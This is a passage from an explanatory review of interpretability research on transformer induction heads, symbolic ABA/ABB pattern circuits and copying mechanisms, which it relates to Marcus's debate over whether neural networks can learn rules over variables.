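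This model did worse than the ordinary model on abstractive tasks. The ordinary model was better on 17 of the 24 tasks with a significant difference. When the answer was kept out, the stricter model was better on 16 of 26 tasks.

The 17 of 24 does not by itself show that abstractive learning depends on copying, because the stricter variant both suppressed copying further and removed much text that had nothing to do with copying. Its similarity threshold of 0.3 is loose, covering a token's four nearest neighbours on average. The variant might also teach a model to avoid words merely related to ones it has seen. This could explain why the model scored about 0% on sentiment in both versions, if "positive" and "negative" are similar enough to count as a match. A control that ignored 52.5% of tokens at random would help separate the effect of less copying from the effect of less training signal.

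### What happened to the induction heads

The HAPAX model still developed some induction heads. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, most of them in a sudden early rise. In the HAPAX model, only one head did, and matching developed gradually over about 1,800 steps. Şahin and colleagues also disabled the ten best-matching heads of each model one at a time. In the HAPAX model, six of these heads lowered the probability of the token that copying would predict, compared with two in the ordinary model. Function vector heads and concept heads, which carry a word's meaning, still formed in the HAPAX model.

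Such heads also occur in larger models trained normally, and they could depend as little as induction heads do on which tokens A and B are. One would expect them to form if the token that followed A earlier is always the wrong answer in training.

Some prefix matching may also arise from the previous-token signal without further training. Şahin and colleagues took the output of the ordinary model's fifth layer at step 5,000, when that layer had a strong previous-token head, and inserted it into the same model as it was before any training. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. That is still low, but the three heads that responded most were among the five best-matching heads at the end of ordinary training. Previous-token heads have other uses, such as assembling words from pieces, so some matching could appear even when copying is not rewarded.

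Before settling on HAPAX, the researchers tried to prevent induction heads directly, but failed. When they penalised attention to the token after an earlier match, the model learned to attend one token further on and copied just as well. A previous-token head had presumably written a record of B at that position. When they reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3, a model with 160 million parameters developed about three times as many induction heads as usual. As long as copying reduces the loss, training seems to produce some circuit that copies.

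### Adding copying to the training text

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention. They mixed short sequences into ordinary training text. Each sequence consisted of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. In another condition, the second half was reversed. The sequences were most frequent at the start of training and tapered to none by the end. The models had 130 million, 500 million or 1 billion parameters, and every condition used the same amount of computation.

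Practice at copying made almost no difference on standard few-shot benchmarks, though it should have helped if copying were what limits in-context learning. On 19 simpler tasks, the billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best. Models trained with the extra sequences were also slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, perhaps because the sequences replaced some of it. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than usual, but in the largest they were no stronger than without the practice. The result at that size is therefore little evidence of what stronger induction heads would do. The models barely learned to copy in reverse, even when they had practised it.

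Sabry and Belz then disabled the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. In the billion-parameter model trained on natural text, accuracy on the simpler tasks fell by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% when they disabled the same number of random heads. In the model given extra training on forward copying, it fell by 14.5%. They conclude that a model can have induction heads without depending on them much, and that the extra training may produce redundant ones.

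The fall of 19.5% does not necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt, because Sabry and Belz also disabled induction heads that act as function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt found a clear effect of disabling induction heads too, before they excluded such heads. In several of the 19 tasks, the answer is in the prompt, and induction heads should matter most in those tasks. The measurements are also noisy, since disabling random heads in the smallest model raised its accuracy by 17%.

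### How a general operation can have a narrow use

Copying accounts for the sudden improvement in predictions late in the context, the repetition of arbitrary strings, and much of a model's skill at tasks whose answers are in the prompt. It doesn't seem to be needed for the beginnings of abstractive learning, at least in models with a billion parameters. Copying therefore explains far less than Olsson and colleagues hoped, but this concerns how many tasks it is useful for, which is separate from how many tokens it works on. Similarly, a program may compare strings in only one place, using a routine that works for any two strings.

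An operation that passes the renaming test exactly could not do abstractive tasks alone. Swapping two tokens that are both absent from a text leaves the text unchanged, so the operation must give them equal probability. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for example, it would have to give "Cairo" the same probability as "banana". Telling them apart requires knowledge about particular tokens, which an operation that treats all tokens alike cannot use. It could still help, for instance by finding the relevant examples for other heads to use.

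So the limited role of induction heads is not evidence for or against their following a rule. A head that copied only common words would be just as useless for naming capitals as one that copied any word. *Illusion or Algorithm?* concludes that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm. That conclusion is about the behaviour of whole models, in which copying heads work alongside heads that depend on learned content. The HAPAX experiments don't settle whether the heads themselves follow a rule, because Şahin and colleagues averaged repetition accuracy over random tokens and did not test whether copying, or its suppression, was equally strong for each token.

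## Attention heads that complete ABA and ABB patterns

Literal copying fails on some tasks that, unlike naming capitals, need no knowledge about particular tokens. For example, most readers would continue "cat dog cat; sun cup" with "sun". The first three words follow the pattern ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, and "sun" completes the same pattern. The pattern works with any words, so a rule over variables could in principle handle the whole task.

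An induction head can't complete "cat dog cat; sun cup" with "sun". The current token, "cup", has not occurred before, so the head finds no match and has nothing to copy. Predicting "sun" requires treating "cat" and "sun" as fillers of one role, A, although they share only their place in the pattern. The examples also determine which role to repeat, so after "cat dog dog; sun cup", which follows ABB, the answer is "cup".

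In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe attention heads that seem to do this. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt had two complete examples and an unfinished third, made of random English tokens that never recurred between examples. With ordinary words, a prompt would look like this:

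```
cat ^ dog ^ cat
pen ^ hat ^ pen
sun ^ cup ^
```

Here an induction head finds matches, but they lead to the wrong answer. In the ABA version, the last token is a caret, and the five earlier carets came before "dog", "cat", "hat", "pen" and "cup". The ideal induction rule gives each of these words a probability of one in five and gives the correct answer, "sun", zero. In the ABB version, it gives the correct answer, "cup", one in five and gives "dog" and "hat" higher probabilities. Llama-3.1 70B answered 95% of 2,000 prompts correctly. Marcus had used the same two patterns in the 1990s to test whether infants learn rules.

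### From token to role and back

Yang and colleagues propose that the model does this in three stages, each with its own group of heads. In the example above, the stages would work as follows.

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads label the third item of each example. At the second "cat", such a head attends to the first "cat" because the two match. A copying head would bring back the token's identity, but this one brings back only its place, "first item in the example". The second "cat" now carries the label A. In an ABB example, the third item would match the second item and get the label B.
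2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the final caret. They attend to the third items of the earlier examples, pick up their label, and write it at the final position as a prediction that the next item is an A.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads use that label as their query. They attend to "sun", which is the A of the unfinished example, and copy it to the output.

The first stage has a precedent in the abstractor, a transformer variant that replaces the usual attention values with a fixed set of learned vectors. Its attention output therefore depends only on which tokens match, not on what the tokens are. Yang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training can produce something similar.

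The third stage assumes that the model has bound the label A to "sun", perhaps with vectors like the binding IDs of Feng and Steinhardt. It also needs a signal, which the account doesn't spell out, to mark the unfinished example. "Cat", "pen" and "sun" are all first items, so a key that recorded only "A" would match all three equally.

### Separating the role from the token

When the model answers "sun", a head that contributes to the answer could be carrying either the token "sun" or the role A. To distinguish these, Yang and colleagues paired prompts that have the same answer but opposite roles.

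| | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Answer | Role of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA prompt | cat dog cat | pen hat pen | sun cup | sun | A |
| ABB prompt | dog cat cat | hat pen pen | cup sun | sun | B |

They used activation patching to replace a head's output on the ABA prompt with its output on the ABB prompt. If the output carries the token "sun", the model's answer should stay the same, since "sun" is correct for both prompts. If it carries the role, the model should answer with the B of the ABA prompt, "cup", which is wrong for both prompts.

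The test for retrieval heads used the opposite design. Both prompts followed the same rule, but one ended in "sun cup" and the other in "cup sun". The answer has the same role in both, so inserting a head's output from one prompt into the other should change the answer only if that output encodes a specific token.

The score is the change in the gap between two logits. Let $y$ be the original answer ("sun") and $y^*$ the answer expected after the intervention ("cup"). Let $f(c)$ be the model's logits on the unaltered prompt and $f(c^*)$ its logits with the inserted output. Then

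$$s = \big(f(c^*)[y^*] - f(c^*)[y]\big) - \big(f(c)[y^*] - f(c)[y]\big)$$

If "sun" leads "cup" by 4 before the intervention and by 3 after it, the score is 1, so the odds of "cup" against "sun" have grown by a factor of about 2.7. Yang and colleagues kept only heads that scored above a threshold, set so that the probability of even one head passing by chance was less than 5%.

The three groups appeared where the account predicts. Role information had an effect first in early layers, at the third item of each example, and then in middle layers, at the final caret. Token information had an effect in still later layers, also at the final caret. Single heads had modest effects. The strongest symbol abstraction heads scored about 0.5, and the strongest symbolic induction heads about 1. The scores show that outputs moved in the predicted direction, but Yang and colleagues don't report how often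 the model's answer flipped.

The attention patterns were also consistent with this account. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. This attention was sharper in the second example than in the first. Symbolic induction heads attended from the final caret to the third items of the earlier examples. Retrieval heads attended to the first item of the unfinished example in ABA prompts and to its second item in ABB prompts.

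Finally, Yang and colleagues disabled the heads in each group from highest score to lowest, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable nearly all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same result. The model evidently needs these high-scoring heads for the task, though the experiment doesn't show what else it needs them for.

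### Whether these are ordinary induction heads

Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads also complete patterns between similar items, so symbolic induction heads might simply be induction heads. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between prefix-matching and symbolic induction scores across all heads in Llama-3.1 70B, and concluded that different heads perform induction and symbolic induction.

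That conclusion is probably right for most heads, but the correlation supports it less strongly than it seems to. Only a small fraction of the 5,120 heads score high on either measure, so a few heads that perform both functions would hardly change the correlation. The function vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied, for example, also tend to score high on induction.

Symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.86 with function vector scores, and Yang and colleagues infer that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same. However, they calculated both scores on ABA and ABB prompts at the final position, so the correlation is between two measures of a head's effect on one task. It doesn't show that these heads carry function vectors for tasks in general. When they measured function vectors at the third item of each example instead, the scores correlated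 with symbol abstraction scores (0.47) but not with symbolic induction scores (0.06). This fits the proposed order, in which early heads identify the role in each example and later heads combine the results.

### What each circuit matches and copies

| | Ordinary induction circuit | ABA/ABB circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What the early head records | Which token came just before each position | Which earlier item the third item repeats |
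| What the middle head matches | The present token with the token before each candidate | The present place in the example with the same place in earlier examples |
| What the middle head copies | A token | A role |
| What happens next | The token goes to the output | A retrieval head fetches the token that fills the role |
| What the variables are | The present token and the token that followed it earlier | The items of each example, whose values change from one example to the next |

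The second row is surprising because, if symbolic induction worked just like ordinary induction with roles in place of tokens, the keys and queries would represent the previous role. ABA and ABB can't test this, because in both patterns the second item always follows A and the third always follows B, so the previous role can't be separated from the position in the example. Yang and colleagues therefore used the four-item patterns AABA, ABCB and ABCC. In AABA, one A comes before another A and one comes before B, so the previous role alone doesn't determine what comes next.

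They measured how similar the heads' keys and queries were across items, then correlated those similarities with the ones each hypothesis predicts. Predictions based on an item's place in the example had a correlation of 0.73 with the keys and 0.63 with the queries, compared with 0.29 and 0.33 for predictions based on the previous role. So these heads seem to find the corresponding slot in earlier examples and read the role there, which "induction over variables" describes only loosely. This lookup may also depend on a regular layout. Every example in a prompt had the same length, so the task doesn't test whether the heads work with an irregular one.

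The larger difference is that an ordinary induction circuit has its roles fixed in the weights, so it always copies the token that came after the match, whatever the prompt. In the ABA/ABB circuit, the model computes the role from the prompt as a vector, and a different vector makes the same retrieval heads fetch a different token. Programmers call this indirection, because the model first computes which variable to look up and then retrieves its value.

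Both circuits pass the renaming test in their ideal forms. The ABA/ABB circuit checks only whether tokens are the same, and everything after that depends on positions and labels. It also gives the right answer for a filler that has appeared only once in the text, which the ideal induction rule can't do here.

### Traces of the token in the role

A role vector should be the same whatever token fills the role. Llama's label for A might instead vary with the token, so that it means "A, filled by cat". Yang and colleagues tested this with representational similarity analysis, which compares the outputs of a group of heads on every pair of prompts. If the outputs represent roles, they should be similar for any two prompts with the same role. If they represent tokens, they should be similar only for prompts with the same token. The table gives the correlation between the observed similarities and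 each prediction.

| Heads | Prediction from roles | Prediction from tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The objection is therefore partly right. The outputs of symbol abstraction heads mostly reflect roles but keep some token identity. The correlation of 0.03 for symbolic induction heads understates how much token identity their outputs keep. The analysis used 40 sets of tokens in four arrangements each, which makes 160 prompts and 12,720 pairs. Only 80 of those pairs have the same answer token, so the other pairs dominate the correlation. In the published plots, pairs with the same token stand out for both groups of heads. The first version of the paper concludes that the model probably implements "an approximate version of these computations".

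A mixed output can still contain a pure role signal in some of its dimensions. Yang and colleagues looked for one by training a linear decoder to tell ABA from ABB using the outputs of these heads, then testing it on prompts with entirely different tokens. It was right 98.6% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads, so part of the output marks the role in the same way for new tokens.

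The decoder doesn't show that later heads read that part and ignore the rest. Wessel provides better evidence in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, which inserted function vectors into prompts with no complete examples. Function vectors are averages over many prompts, so they should contain little that is specific to any token. When suitably scaled, they raised accuracy to as much as 86%, largely replacing the induction stage. The later stages can apparently use a signal that depends little on particular fillers.

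The signal may also depend on the format of the input. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that function vectors can change a model's behaviour even if they vary with that format, according to *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026). A role vector that varied with the punctuation between items would be less abstract than Yang and colleagues suggest, even if it worked for every filler.

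It is also unclear whether the label stands for a role or for a whole rule. In these prompts, the third item is an A exactly when the example follows ABA, so a head whose output encoded the rule ABA would pass the patching, similarity and decoding tests just as well as one whose output encoded the role A. Testing patterns that differ but end in the same role, such as AABA and ABCA, would distinguish the two possibilities. If the heads represent roles, their outputs at the last item should be similar for both patterns.

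Whichever it is, the signal is somewhat related to whether the model answers correctly. The outputs of symbolic induction heads matched the role prediction less well on prompts that Llama answered wrongly (a correlation of 0.49) than on those it answered correctly (0.63). The gap was smaller for symbol abstraction heads (0.47 against 0.52).

### Thirteen models and two harder tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching experiments on 12 more models, using ten examples per prompt. All the models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, which have 2 to 72 billion parameters, completed the patterns almost perfectly, and all had significant heads of each kind in the expected layer order.

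The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had significant symbolic induction and retrieval heads, but very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. GPT-2 has ordinary induction heads, so a model can evidently have these without the first stage of the abstract mechanism. Yang and colleagues suggest that the abstract mechanism may appear only above a certain model size or amount of training data. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma that succeeded has about 2 billion.

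Adding examples to the prompt strengthens the circuit. Wessel traced it in three model families and found that it was already working when accuracy was still low. The contribution of individual heads grew by up to eight times from one example to ten. Inserting activations from prompts with more examples into prompts with one example raised accuracy from 17% to 88%, so the model can often apply a rule even when a single example is too weak to establish it.

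The three stages may not be the only way to solve the task. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on a similar task. They found symbol abstraction heads, but instead of the other two groups, they found a rule-dependent rotation of the final position's vector.

Even Llama-3.1 70B doesn't use exactly the same heads for ABA and ABB. Across all heads, scores for the two patterns had a correlation of 0.49 for symbol abstraction, 0.54 for symbolic induction and 0.83 for retrieval. The two patterns largely share the heads that fetch the token, while the heads that work out the role are more specialised.

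Yang and colleagues also tried two tasks with relations other than sameness. In letter-string analogies, the prompt shows [i j k] becoming [i j l], and the model has to turn [w x y] into [w x z]. In verbal analogies, the model has to continue pairs of synonyms or antonyms, such as "rich : poor". The researchers used patching and found the same three stages in both tasks. But in verbal analogies, the symbolic induction scores for synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so the heads that mattered for one relation tended not to matter for the other.

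Neither task could pass the renaming test. Finding the letter after "y" requires knowing the alphabet, and a renaming that swapped "z" with "q" would make the expected answer [w x q], which no model that knows the alphabet should give. In Llama, the multilayer perceptrons seem to supply this knowledge. They affected the answer mostly after the retrieval heads did, which suggests that the model first uses a general mechanism to fetch "y" from the unfinished example, then converts it to "z" with a learned table of letters.

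## Whether a rule over variables can be learned

Marcus used the patterns ABA and ABB to show that very young infants extend a pattern to sounds they have never heard. He argued that the neural networks of the time couldn't do this because they had no variables. He also argued that a learner can't build variables out of associations, so it must have the capacity for them before learning starts. Induction heads look like a counterexample, since they form during training and nobody designs them in. But they are one only if a transformer doesn't already have the capacity for variables before training.

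### Infants and new syllables

In 1999, Marcus and three colleagues played two minutes of synthetic speech to 16 seven-month-old infants. Some heard three-syllable sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li". Others heard ABB, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na". The infants then heard test sentences made only of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Each test sentence repeated for up to 15 seconds while the infant looked at a flashing light, and the researchers timed how long it looked. Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer when the sentence had the unfamiliar pattern. The average looking time was 9.0 seconds for the unfamiliar pattern and 6.3 seconds for the familiar one.

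Because the syllables were new, the infants couldn't have told the two kinds of sentence apart by statistics about which syllable follows which. They might still have learned a sequence of sound types, such as voiced, unvoiced, voiced. A second experiment used syllables that ruled this out, and again 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. The infants might also have noticed only whether a syllable came twice in a row, which happens in ABB but not in ABA. A third experiment compared ABB with AAB, which both contain a doubled syllable, and all 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants represent relations such as "the first item is the same as the third", between placeholders that any item can fill.

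Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, disputed this from the start. *Artificial grammar learning by infants* argued that a perceptual explanation is simpler and fits more of the experiments in which infants lose interest in what they have heard repeatedly. It reported a successful simulation with an auto-associator, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Looking times can't show which mechanism produced them, or that the mechanism is innate. A seven-month-old has spent months listening to speech and may have learned to notice repetition.

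The experimental result itself is now in doubt. In *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (2023), Geambașu, Spit and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories, using the original syllables. The infants looked for 6.60 seconds at the unfamiliar pattern and 6.52 at the familiar one. The data were about three times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. Two of the laboratories had technical faults (one played the test sentences in a fixed order, and the other lost some trials), but none of the four found a difference close to the original. Geambașu and colleagues suggest that the sounds of English may have been too new to Dutch infants for them to attend to the pattern. They also cite a meta-analysis of more than 60 related studies, which found an overall effect but also great variation and signs that failed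 attempts had gone unpublished. More recently, *Brief Report*, a study that followed 86 infants from a larger multi-laboratory project over six months, found no evidence of rule learning.

If seven-month-olds can't reliably do the task, children have more time to learn how. But older children and adults do extend rules to new items, so Marcus's claim about networks still needs an answer.

### Why a network ignores an input it never met

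Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking eliminative connectionism*, argued that people extend universal relations to arbitrary items. For example, people told "if glork then frum" and "glork" infer "frum". To do the same, a network would have to generalise outside the space of its training examples, and Marcus claimed that the popular kinds of network could not learn to do this. He limited the claim to those architectures and allowed that a network that implements symbol manipulation might avoid the problem.

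The reason lies in how error correction changes weights. Take a network with no hidden layer, whose output $y_i$ is the sum of the inputs $x_j$ multiplied by weights $w_{ij}$. If $t_i$ is the correct output and η a small step size, each example changes a weight by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(t_i - y_i)\,x_j$$

If input j is 0 in every example, training never changes the weights from that input. The change to a weight into output i also depends on the error of that output alone, not on the errors of other outputs, so training one output doesn't help another.

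These two facts explain the network that answered 1110 when Marcus gave it 1111. Its training items, 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, always ended in 0. If all weights start at zero, the simplified network learns

$$y_1 = y_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_3), \qquad y_2 = x_2, \qquad y_4 = 0$$

The first and third digits always agree in training, so the network relies partly on each. Given 1111, it produces 1, 1, 1 and 0, because three of its four outputs have learned to copy and the fourth has learned only to output 0. Hidden layers don't remove the problem at the input, because the change to an input's weight is still proportional to that input's value.

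*Generalizing Outside the Training Set* proves this for a broad class of learners, including standard deep networks trained by backpropagation, though the result depends on how the inputs are encoded. Suppose a learner sees two-letter words and learns that AA and BB are acceptable but AB and BA are not. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) points out that people can then judge that YY is acceptable and YZ isn't, even if they have never seen Y or Z in such a word.

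A symmetry shows why the network can't. Suppose it has one set of input units for the first letter and another for the second, and the units for Y and Z are swapped in the second set only. No training word contains Y or Z, so the swap leaves the training data unchanged, but it turns YY into YZ. If the learning procedure doesn't depend on how the units are numbered, the trained network must therefore rate the two words alike on average.

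Sharing weights between places breaks the symmetry. If one weight w serves all four digits, so that $y_i = w x_i$, training on the first three digits moves w to 1, and the network answers 1111 correctly. Convolutional networks share weights in this way, applying the same ones at every place in the input. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, found that such networks could learn both the identity function and rules about sequences of words when tested on features that had never occurred in training. Marcus could reply that a designer who uses one weight for every digit has already built in the variable, and that training only has to find the weight's value.

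### What a transformer has before training

A transformer has several features of this kind before training. It applies the same weights at every position, and its single embedding table gives a token the same vector wherever it appears. Attention compares positions by dot products and moves whatever vector is at one position to another.

A single embedding table defeats the argument about Y and Z, because their vectors can't be swapped at the second place alone. Swapping them everywhere turns YY into ZZ and YZ into ZY, so the acceptable word stays acceptable. Even random token vectors, if they have enough dimensions, match themselves far better than they match one another. A head that has learned from other tokens to compare a query directly with a key could therefore tell Y from Z even if neither appeared in training.

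Someone who thinks the variables were built in can therefore say that induction heads confirm Marcus's view. Attention retrieves whatever a position contains, and training determines only which positions it retrieves from. On this reading, the transformer is the kind of architecture Marcus thought might escape the limitation.

One argument that the variables were learned is that an untrained transformer does not represent the role "the token before this one". A first-layer head has to learn to represent it, and could have stored associations between words instead. The two-layer model that Song and colleagues trained had all the features listed above, but it memorised its segments when they came from too small a pool. Griffiths and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work on compositional generalisation, where new architectures alone did not solve the problem and training on perfectly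 systematic data did not produce systematic behaviour.

The amount of training needed is a weaker objection for induction heads than for language models in general. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn language from 10 million to 100 million words, while large models train on trillions of tokens. But the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads start to form after about 46 million tokens in a model trained with small batches. The two minutes of speech in the infant experiment correspond to the prompt rather than to training, and the heads in Llama-3.1 70B pick up an ABA pattern from two examples in a prompt.

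On both readings, the circuit is absent at the start of training and present later, and features of the architecture help it form. The readings differ on whether those features are necessary, and the obvious test is to remove them.

### Removing attention

Li and Webb did this with small networks trained on ABA and ABB. Each prompt had five tokens, such as "cat dog cat sun cup", and the network had to supply the sixth, here "sun". The standard network had the dimensions of GPT-2 small. To find out whether it represented the role of the third token separately from the token itself, they averaged its internal vectors at that position over 1,000 ABA prompts, where the third token is an A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens, where it is a B. They then changed the vector z at the third token of a new ABA prompt, at every layer, to

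$$z - \hat{e}_A + \hat{e}_B$$

where $\hat{e}_A$ and $\hat{e}_B$ are the two averages. A network that represents roles should now answer "cup". The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the answer changes in this way. The table shows how it depended on the training data.

| What varied | Setting | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | 200 | Near 0% |
| | 100,000 or more | 100% |
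| Size of the vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% |
| | 100 tokens | 5% |
| | 500 tokens or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% |
| | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that always had one role | None | 98% |
| | All | Near 0% |

The networks trained on 200 prompts had memorised them and failed on new ones. Those in the bottom rows did well on new prompts of the kind they had trained on. When half of the tokens occur only as A and the other half only as B, a network can identify the rule from a stored list of the tokens in each half, without comparing the tokens in the prompt. If the third token belongs to the A half, the rule is ABA. Li and Webb then reversed the halves, so that a network relying on the list would take an ABA prompt for ABB and give the wrong answer. With 100 tokens, the networks trained on fully biased data failed this test, but those with larger vocabularies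 passed it however biased their training data had been.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the bottom row of the table. A network that passes the reversed test has presumably learned the comparison, so the intervention should work on it. The experiments on bias used vocabularies from 100 to 20,000 tokens. If the 98% comes from a large vocabulary, the fall to near zero conflicts with the success on reversed roles. If it comes from a vocabulary of 100, the 98% conflicts with the 5% elsewhere in the table. The flip rate fell steadily as bias increased, so the direction of the effect is clear, but the 98% and near-zero figures may not be comparable with the rest.

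The 0% for a vocabulary of 50 also depends on the length of training. Li and Webb measured the flip rate when a network's accuracy first reached 95%, and it rose sharply with longer training even for the small vocabularies. With 50 tokens, this took about 6.5 times as long as reaching good accuracy. A much smaller network, with two layers and two heads, took longer to reach good accuracy on the same 50 tokens, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. Varied data therefore seem to make the shortcut less useful, much as induction heads form only when repeated pairs are frequent and reliable enough for copying to be useful.

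Changing the architecture mattered much less. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the flip rate stayed at 100% when Li and Webb forced queries, keys and values to share one matrix, and fell to about 90% when they replaced the dot product with a small learned network. They also tested a network without attention, which joined the vectors of all the tokens into one vector and passed it through four hidden layers. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, though its accuracy took about 40,000 training steps to level off near 100%, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. They conclude that data diversity drives the development of symbolic mechanisms and that the transformer's built-in features aren't necessary.

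The result for attention is strong, but all these networks used a single embedding table both to encode the input and to score the possible answers. "Cat" therefore entered the network as the same vector in the first and third positions, and the network used that vector to score "cat" as an answer. This reuse defeats the argument about Y and Z. One variant was meant to remove weight sharing between positions, but it gave each position its own weights only in the multilayer perceptrons, not in attention.

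The test prompts also seem to have used tokens from the training vocabulary. With 50 tokens there are about 11 million possible prompts, of which training covered 2 million, and with 500 tokens there are more than 120 billion. A network that succeeds on new prompts from the larger vocabularies can't have memorised them. But in the experiments with 10,000 tokens, each token had occurred about 2,000 times in training on average. Marcus asked about an item that never appeared in training, and these results don't answer that question. Models such as those of Huang and colleagues provide closer evidence, because they received new random token vectors with every training sequence and still learned to use the context.

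Li and Webb list further limits. Their networks were small and trained on a single artificial task at a time. The networks did not develop the symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads of large models, and nobody knows how the network without attention represents roles. The intervention on that network was also less specific. The network has no separate vector for the third token, so they had to shift its whole internal state.

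Their second task is closer to ordinary induction. The prompt "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" should lead to "tall", the token that followed "Bob" earlier. A standard induction head would solve this, but Li and Webb looked instead for the binding labels that Feng and Steinhardt found in language models, and replaced one pair's label with the other's. This changed the answer every time, both in the transformer and in a network without attention. When each token served only as a name or only as an attribute in training, the replacement changed the transformer's answer 44% of the time.

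A network without attention heads can learn to complete a repeated pair, at least when the prompt always has the same five positions. It has separate weights for each position, so what it learns about the fifth doesn't carry over to a sixth. An induction head uses the same weights whether the match is three tokens back or three thousand.

A sharper experiment would train such networks with a separate embedding table for each place and keep some tokens out of one place during training. By the symmetry argument, they should fail on those tokens. If networks with one shared table succeeded on tokens absent from training, a learner would only need to start out representing an item the same way wherever it occurs. That is a kind of innate structure, but much less than a built-in system for manipulating symbols.

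### Building the copying in

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, went the other way and gave transformers a copying mechanism before training. Beside the usual output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, their models have a copying head, which spreads a probability $\alpha_\tau$ over the positions τ in the text so far. The probability it gives to a token v is the total for the positions where v stands:

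$$p_{\text{copy}}(v) = \sum_{\tau:\, x_\tau = v} \alpha_\tau$$

The final prediction mixes the two distributions, with a weight λ that the model computes at each step:

$$p(v) = (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{vocab}}(v) + \lambda\, p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

For example, suppose the ordinary prediction gives "sat" a probability of 0.05, the copying head puts 0.9 on an earlier "sat", and λ is 0.8. The result is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.73. The copying head copies whichever token is at the position it attends to, so a token with a badly trained output vector copies as well as any other. In that respect, the designers have built the variable into the model. The model still has to learn where to look and when to copy, and it learns this from ordinary next-token prediction alone.

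The clearest gain came on a task where each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. Models with 135 million parameters had to learn it with vocabularies of 8,000 to 512,000 symbols. The ordinary transformer reached only 34% accuracy with the largest vocabulary, while the model with a copying head solved the task at every size. Godey and Artzi attribute the difference to the output layer, where correction signals for hundreds of thousands of tokens must pass back through 576 dimensions. On ordinary text, more than 99% of the signal, measured by its length, is lost there. The copying head has one score for each position instead of one for each vocabulary item, and early in a text up to 85% of its signal gets through.

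This obstacle differs from the one Marcus described, in which each output learns only from its own error. But both arise because the network has a separate output for every item, and both stop it from learning a rule it has the capacity to represent. A test on models that predict single bytes supports this explanation. These models have only 257 outputs, so nothing has to pass through a narrower layer, and the copying head gave them no advantage.

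On 128-token sequences of repeated random tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter models with a copying head had 4 induction heads, while ordinary models of the same size had 13 to 15. A head counted as an induction head if it gave, on average, more than 0.3 of its attention to the token that induction would predict. The models with fewer induction heads were better at copying. With full attention, they predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length. The ordinary model got worse as the repeats moved further apart. At 2,048 tokens its average loss was 13.8 nats, worse than the 10.8 nats from guessing uniformly among 49,152 tokens. That length was well within its training context, so the copying an ordinary transformer learns can depend heavily on distance as well as on the token.

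Ordinary models build more than a dozen heads for copying, but far fewer when an added mechanism does part of the copying for them. If attention already amounted to a finished copying rule, the addition should have changed little, so the result favours the view that training contributes a good deal of the rule. The four remaining heads don't show that some of the circuit is always needed, but the copying head itself must learn to match. To find B after a repeated A, its key at B's position has to carry the identity of A, and the layers below presumably still bring that information forward from the previous token.

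Godey and Artzi also tried adding a copying mechanism to ordinary models that were already trained. It looked up earlier positions whose internal vectors were similar to the current one and proposed the tokens that had followed them. When they tuned the weight given to these proposals, the best value was at most 0.002, and predictions hardly improved. The built-in head helped mainly because the rest of the network trained along with it. When Godey and Artzi stopped its gradients from reaching the other layers, most of the benefit disappeared.

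## Whether the circuit amounts to tacit knowledge of a rule

Researchers have to find out which rule a trained induction circuit follows, whereas the designers of a hand-built copying head already know its rule. The model's behaviour doesn't settle the question, because at least two rules fit a model that completes every repeated pair. The previous-token circuit attends to a position whose preceding token matches the present one, while the pointer heads in GPT-2 find the earlier occurrence of the present token and move one place to the right. A stored table with an entry for every pair of tokens fits as well. Ideal versions of all three would make the same predictions on any text.

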